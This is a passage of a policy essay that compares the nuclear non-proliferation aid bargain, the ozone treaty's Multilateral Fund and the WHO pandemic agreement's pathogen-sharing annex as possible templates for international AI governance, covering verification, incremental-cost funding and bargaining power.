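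In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) examined the IAEA's own aid programme, which is closer to the exchange the treaty describes. They found that states that had received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The fuel cycle includes enriching uranium and reprocessing used fuel, the two steps that can also produce material for a bomb. The finding is not evidence against aid for cancer treatment or crop breeding.

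The results of both studies could be biased if countries sought civilian aid because they were already considering weapons. Suppose 20 of 100 countries want a bomb, and half of those 20 will start a programme whether or not they get aid. Sixteen of the 20 obtain civilian aid, compared with 24 of the other 80. Eight of the 40 aided countries (20%) then start a programme, compared with two of the 60 unaided ones (3%). Aid appears to make a weapons programme six times as likely, although it has no effect in this example. Statistical controls can reduce this problem, but researchers cannot directly observe a government's secret intentions.

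Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann in an exchange titled *Correspondence*. In his own research, Kroenig had attributed nuclear proliferation to sensitive assistance, such as help with enrichment plants, rather than to civilian cooperation in general. Counting agreements is also a flawed measure, because it gives an agreement to train ten students the same weight as one to build a large reactor.

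Other critics doubt that the overall effect is harmful. Hymans (2011) argues that civilian cooperation may often hold back developing countries' weapons programmes. His main case is Yugoslavia, where contacts abroad let nuclear scientists leave a badly run state programme. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that nuclear power increases a country's technical ability to build a bomb, but argues that it also attracts more scrutiny and gives the country more to lose from sanctions, because its power stations depend on foreign fuel and parts. In his data, these political effects largely offset the technical one.

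The studies therefore disagree about civilian aid in general, but the evidence gives more reason to worry about help with steps that lead directly to a weapon. They also don't settle the larger question of whether the promise of aid brought many countries into the treaty and kept them there, even if the aid itself made a few weapons programmes easier. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many governments feared in the 1960s. Alliances, the cost of weapons and pressure from the superpowers probably explain much of that, and there is no way to observe what would have happened without the treaty.

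### How far the nuclear case applies to AI

The record of nuclear aid is directly relevant to O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*. Providing subsidised use of models, or computing capacity to run them, is closer to providing medical isotopes, while providing a cluster large enough to train a frontier model would be closer to providing an enrichment plant.

The nuclear comparison is most disputed over verification. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that with enough preparation, the difficulties of verifying an AI treaty could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have already managed. His conclusion applies to AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could find and count. Afina and Lewis (2023) take the opposite view in a Chatham House article, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*.

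Both views are reasonable, but for different stages of an AI system's life. Inspectors can count chips while a developer trains a model. After training, someone can copy the model's weights and leave the originals in place, whereas stolen plutonium is missing from the stock. Inspectors can do almost nothing once the weights have leaked.

Nuclear negotiators also agreed on what they were trying to prevent, since everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima. Governments have no such shared understanding of AI, and the American president has called the gravest risks a hoax. Countries such as Brazil, South Korea and Sweden also had plausible ways of building a bomb, which made their promise of restraint valuable to other states. Most excluded countries have no plausible way of building frontier AI, so they have no comparable option to give up in return for aid.

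### The fund that brought China and India into the ozone treaty

CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to cut their use of CFCs and gave developing countries extra time, but China and India stayed out.

By 1990 the treaty's members accounted for over 90% of the production and use of these chemicals, but future growth threatened to undo their work. Mostafa Tolba, head of the UN Environment Programme, warned a meeting in London that two of the newly industrializing countries outside the treaty had over a third of the world's population. Unless such countries received incentives to skip CFCs altogether, he said, there could be "no meaningful Protocol". The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990)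 also records complaints from developing countries that had joined, including one that said its CFC quota forced it to turn investors away.

In response, governments created the Multilateral Fund. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/8*, the fund pays only the extra expense of obeying the treaty, called the "agreed incremental costs". If a refrigerator factory could install a new CFC production line for $3 million or an ozone-safe one for $3.5 million, the fund would pay the $500,000 difference. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV* requires the most cost-effective option, taking into account the country's industrial strategy. Rich countries contribute according to the scale the UN uses for its own budget, and the money is supposed to come on top of other aid.

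Developing countries also shared control of the fund, holding seven of the 14 seats on its first executive committee. When members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of all votes and a majority within each group. Rich countries can therefore block a decision, but they cannot pass one without support from most of the developing countries voting. If 70 developing and 30 rich countries voted, the 70 could reach two-thirds alone but would still need 16 of the rich countries.

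The first budget was $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with more promised if China and India joined. The Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990) put the maximum at $240 million. Margaret Thatcher made a similar offer for Britain, pledging at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. Contributors therefore committed the larger sums only on the condition that the countries they most wanted joined.

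At the end of the London meeting, India's representative said the new text met many of her country's concerns, and both she and her Chinese colleague promised to recommend it at home. A year later China announced it would join, and members raised the budget to $200 million, according to a written answer to the UK Parliament (1991). India followed in 1992. Seventeen countries had joined within a year of the London meeting, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*.

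### Money, trade restrictions and substitutes

Trade restrictions reinforced the fund. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, partly to stop manufacturers from moving production there, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Countries that stayed out would find it increasingly hard to buy the chemicals or sell products containing them. Barrett, an economist who studies public goods, has long considered this threat essential to the treaty's success.

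Timing suggests that the money mattered as well. The trade restrictions were in the 1987 text, yet China and India did not join until the fund existed. But the restrictions took effect in stages from 1990, so the pressure to join grew just as the money arrived, and their effects are hard to separate. The evidence for China is more direct. *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* concludes that access to the fund was a major reason China ratified.

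That study also found that how the fund paid made a large difference. At first the fund paid for individual projects, which left loopholes because paying one factory to give up CFCs achieves little if its competitor starts using more. It later paid for whole industrial sectors, which closed the major loopholes and allowed China to meet its targets. An AI programme that paid one data centre to screen its customers would have the same weakness if a dangerous customer could move to another centre.

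Substitutes for CFCs made the bargain affordable. Chemical companies were developing them by the late 1980s, and households did not care which gas their refrigerators used. The substitutes worked well enough for countries to stop using CFCs without giving up refrigeration. Some turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed to reduce one group of them, HFCs, in the Kigali Amendment of 2016.

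Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The Multilateral Fund's listed budgets for 1991 to 2026 total $6.2 billion, or about $170 million a year. This figure slightly overstates what donors paid, because some budgets included money left over from earlier ones.

The most recent negotiations went less well. A technical panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money. This is 41% to 57% of the estimated need and 28% less than the previous budget. Donors may have wanted the fund to spend what it already had. They may also be less willing to pay now that the fund mainly supports cuts in HFCs, which harm the climate but not the ozone layer.

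Verification is imperfect even for this treaty. Governments report their own figures, which scientists can compare with atmospheric measurements. For one gas, HFC-23, the two do not match. Delegates at the November meeting responded by encouraging countries to share data voluntarily and asking for more analysis. Still, the comparison shows that someone's figures are wrong. AI has no equivalent of the atmosphere, where every violation eventually leaves a trace that any country can measure.

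### Is the ozone treaty a model for AI?

Researchers had warned against copying the ozone treaty well before anyone proposed doing so for AI. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, called it "particularly remarkable, and remarkably particular". Pfluger (2010) examined why China and India ratified it and reached the conclusion in his title, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*. One major contributor to the treaty's fund also insisted in London that nobody should treat the fund as a precedent for other negotiations.

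AI lacks several features of the ozone case. There is no accepted list of dangerous models as there was of ozone-depleting chemicals, and no substitute that gives a leading developer the same profits and power as the next frontier model. Rich countries in 1990 also knew roughly what they would get for their money, because less CFC production in India meant fewer skin cancers in Europe and Australia. An AI programme in India might reduce fraud there, help catch a dangerous model or do nothing for anyone abroad, depending on what it paid for.

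Incremental cost could still be useful for some AI duties. If Ghana agreed to license large data centres and report serious incidents, someone could calculate how much more its regulator had to spend. That calculation would not work for an agreement not to build a superintelligent system, because Ghana has no plans to build one.

### Samples in exchange for vaccines

The pandemic treaty asks poorer countries to share pathogen samples rather than give something up. The idea of getting access to vaccines in return goes back to 2007, when Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the World Health Organization (WHO) because companies could use them to develop vaccines that Indonesians might never be able to afford. WHO members agreed on a sharing system for influenza in 2011, but it did not cover coronaviruses, and rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines.

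The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025 (WHO, 2025). Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of germs that could cause a pandemic. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to provide the WHO with 20% of their production as they made it during a pandemic, at least half as a donation and the rest at affordable prices, according to the Lowy Institute's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement*. The WHO would then distribute it.

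The number of doses the WHO receives depends on which manufacturers sign. If the world makes a billion doses a month, the WHO receives 200 million of them if every manufacturer has signed, but only 100 million if manufacturers with half of the capacity have not. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left the WHO in January 2026.

A fixed share of production was one of the main gains for developing countries in the 2025 talks, according to the Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025). But the negotiators left the working rules to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", and countries cannot put the agreement into effect without it. The annex matters even more because the rest of the agreement relies heavily on voluntary commitments, as the Third World Network, an advocacy group, has complained.

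### Why the annex is still unfinished

Governments missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and gave themselves another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, explains that they disagree about when a company's obligations should begin. In December 2025, more than 80 countries, mostly developing ones, submitted draft contracts that would tie access to enforceable benefits from the outset. The EU and other industrialized countries replied that blanket obligations from the earliest stage of research could slow that research, burden small firms and drive users to other sources.

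There were two proposals by July. African countries want each country or region to keep control of its samples and raw data, with users signing contracts for access. The EU wants to connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules. Both proposals include binding contracts and a network of laboratories coordinated by the WHO, so the two sides are closer than they sound in their speeches.

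The dispute is about how much bargaining power a sample provides. *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026) argues that it provides little reliable power, because companies can often get the same germ or its sequence elsewhere. Suppose a new virus has reached five countries, and each has an 80% chance of withholding it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one shares it is 67%, and it rises to 89% once the virus has reached ten countries. Bargaining power therefore declines as the disease spreads, which is when poorer countries most need vaccines.

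Pakistan rejected this reasoning in November. Its representative said that being able to find a sequence somewhere is not the same as "timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access". A company that invests in a vaccine has reason to want a clear legal right to its starting material, but in an emergency it might well start work first and settle the legal questions later.

Love proposes moving the exchange to the point of sale. Governments decide which vaccines companies may sell in their countries, and could require companies to share benefits before approving a vaccine, without having to prove which sample a company had used. A country with a large market could enforce this more easily than one with a small market. If a poor country's health ministry refused approval, its own people would go without the vaccine, so the idea depends on rich countries imposing the condition on their own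 companies.

Virtually all the regional groups that spoke at the opening of the September round stressed contracts (Cullinan, 2026, in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). The talks moved slowly on basics such as which germs count as having pandemic potential, and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, reports signs of convergence but no consensus. In November, Algeria repeated for the African countries that access and benefits are "two inseparable pillars", and Indonesia said no country wanted to depend on charity (Cullinan, 2026, in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). That round also ended without a deal. The new aim is to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

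The pandemic exchange has therefore not changed anyone's behaviour yet, and it may never take effect. Negotiators of an AI framework convention could easily repeat the pattern by agreeing on principles first and leaving the payments to a later protocol. That order doesn't always fail. The ozone treaty grew out of a 1985 convention that set no limits on any chemical, and the fund came five years after that convention. But ozone negotiators could point to a growing hole over Antarctica, whereas interest in pandemics has faded since COVID-19.

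AI resembles the pandemic case most closely in what the poorer side has to offer. A Kenyan tester who finds that a model gives dangerous help in Swahili has information the developer needs, but only until someone else finds the same fault. That information is easy to copy, like a genetic sequence. Mottley's demand for an emergency switch as a condition of sale is an AI counterpart to Love's alternative.

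### Conditions for a working exchange

| Condition | Nuclear | Ozone | Pandemics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something to count | Uranium and plutonium | Tonnes of chemicals | Vaccine doses, but hardly the use of sequences | Large clusters of chips, but not copied models |
| Agreement on the harm | Strong | Strong by 1990 | Strong on disease | Weak on the gravest risks |
| A good substitute | For electricity, but not for military power | Yes | None for the sample itself | Smaller models for many everyday uses; none for leadership at the frontier |
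| A payer that gains | Yes, though suppliers had other motives | Yes, clearly | Yes, but the gain is uncertain and delayed | For weakest-link risks |
| Something valuable on the poorer side | The option to build a bomb | Control over future emissions | Samples, while they are scarce | Local test results, data centre licences and some minerals |

The ozone treaty is the only one of the three that met every condition, and it is also the clearest success. But one success can't show which conditions were necessary, particularly since the treaty combined payment with trade restrictions. The nuclear case suggests that a treaty can last for decades without a good substitute or a tight link between aid and restraint, although in that case superpowers were also willing to put pressure on their own allies.

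AI comes closest to the ozone case in cyber defence and incident response. The harm is visible, donors gain when fewer attacks spread to them, and an outsider can check whether a country has a working response team. A fund could pay the agreed extra cost of such duties, as the ozone fund does. If a small country needed five more staff at $50,000 each and $150,000 for equipment, the total would be $400,000 a year. Covering 100 countries for three years would cost $120 million, less than the ozone fund's first budget even before adjusting for inflation.

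Such a fund would not restrain anyone at the frontier of AI. Rich countries were cutting their own CFCs in 1990, before they asked India to follow on a slower schedule, and many wanted to finish by 1997. The five nuclear powers kept their weapons while asking other treaty members to do without, and those members have resented it ever since. The countries that lead in AI have not yet accepted binding limits on their own developers, so if they asked others for restraint now, the request would look much more like the nuclear bargain than the ozone one.
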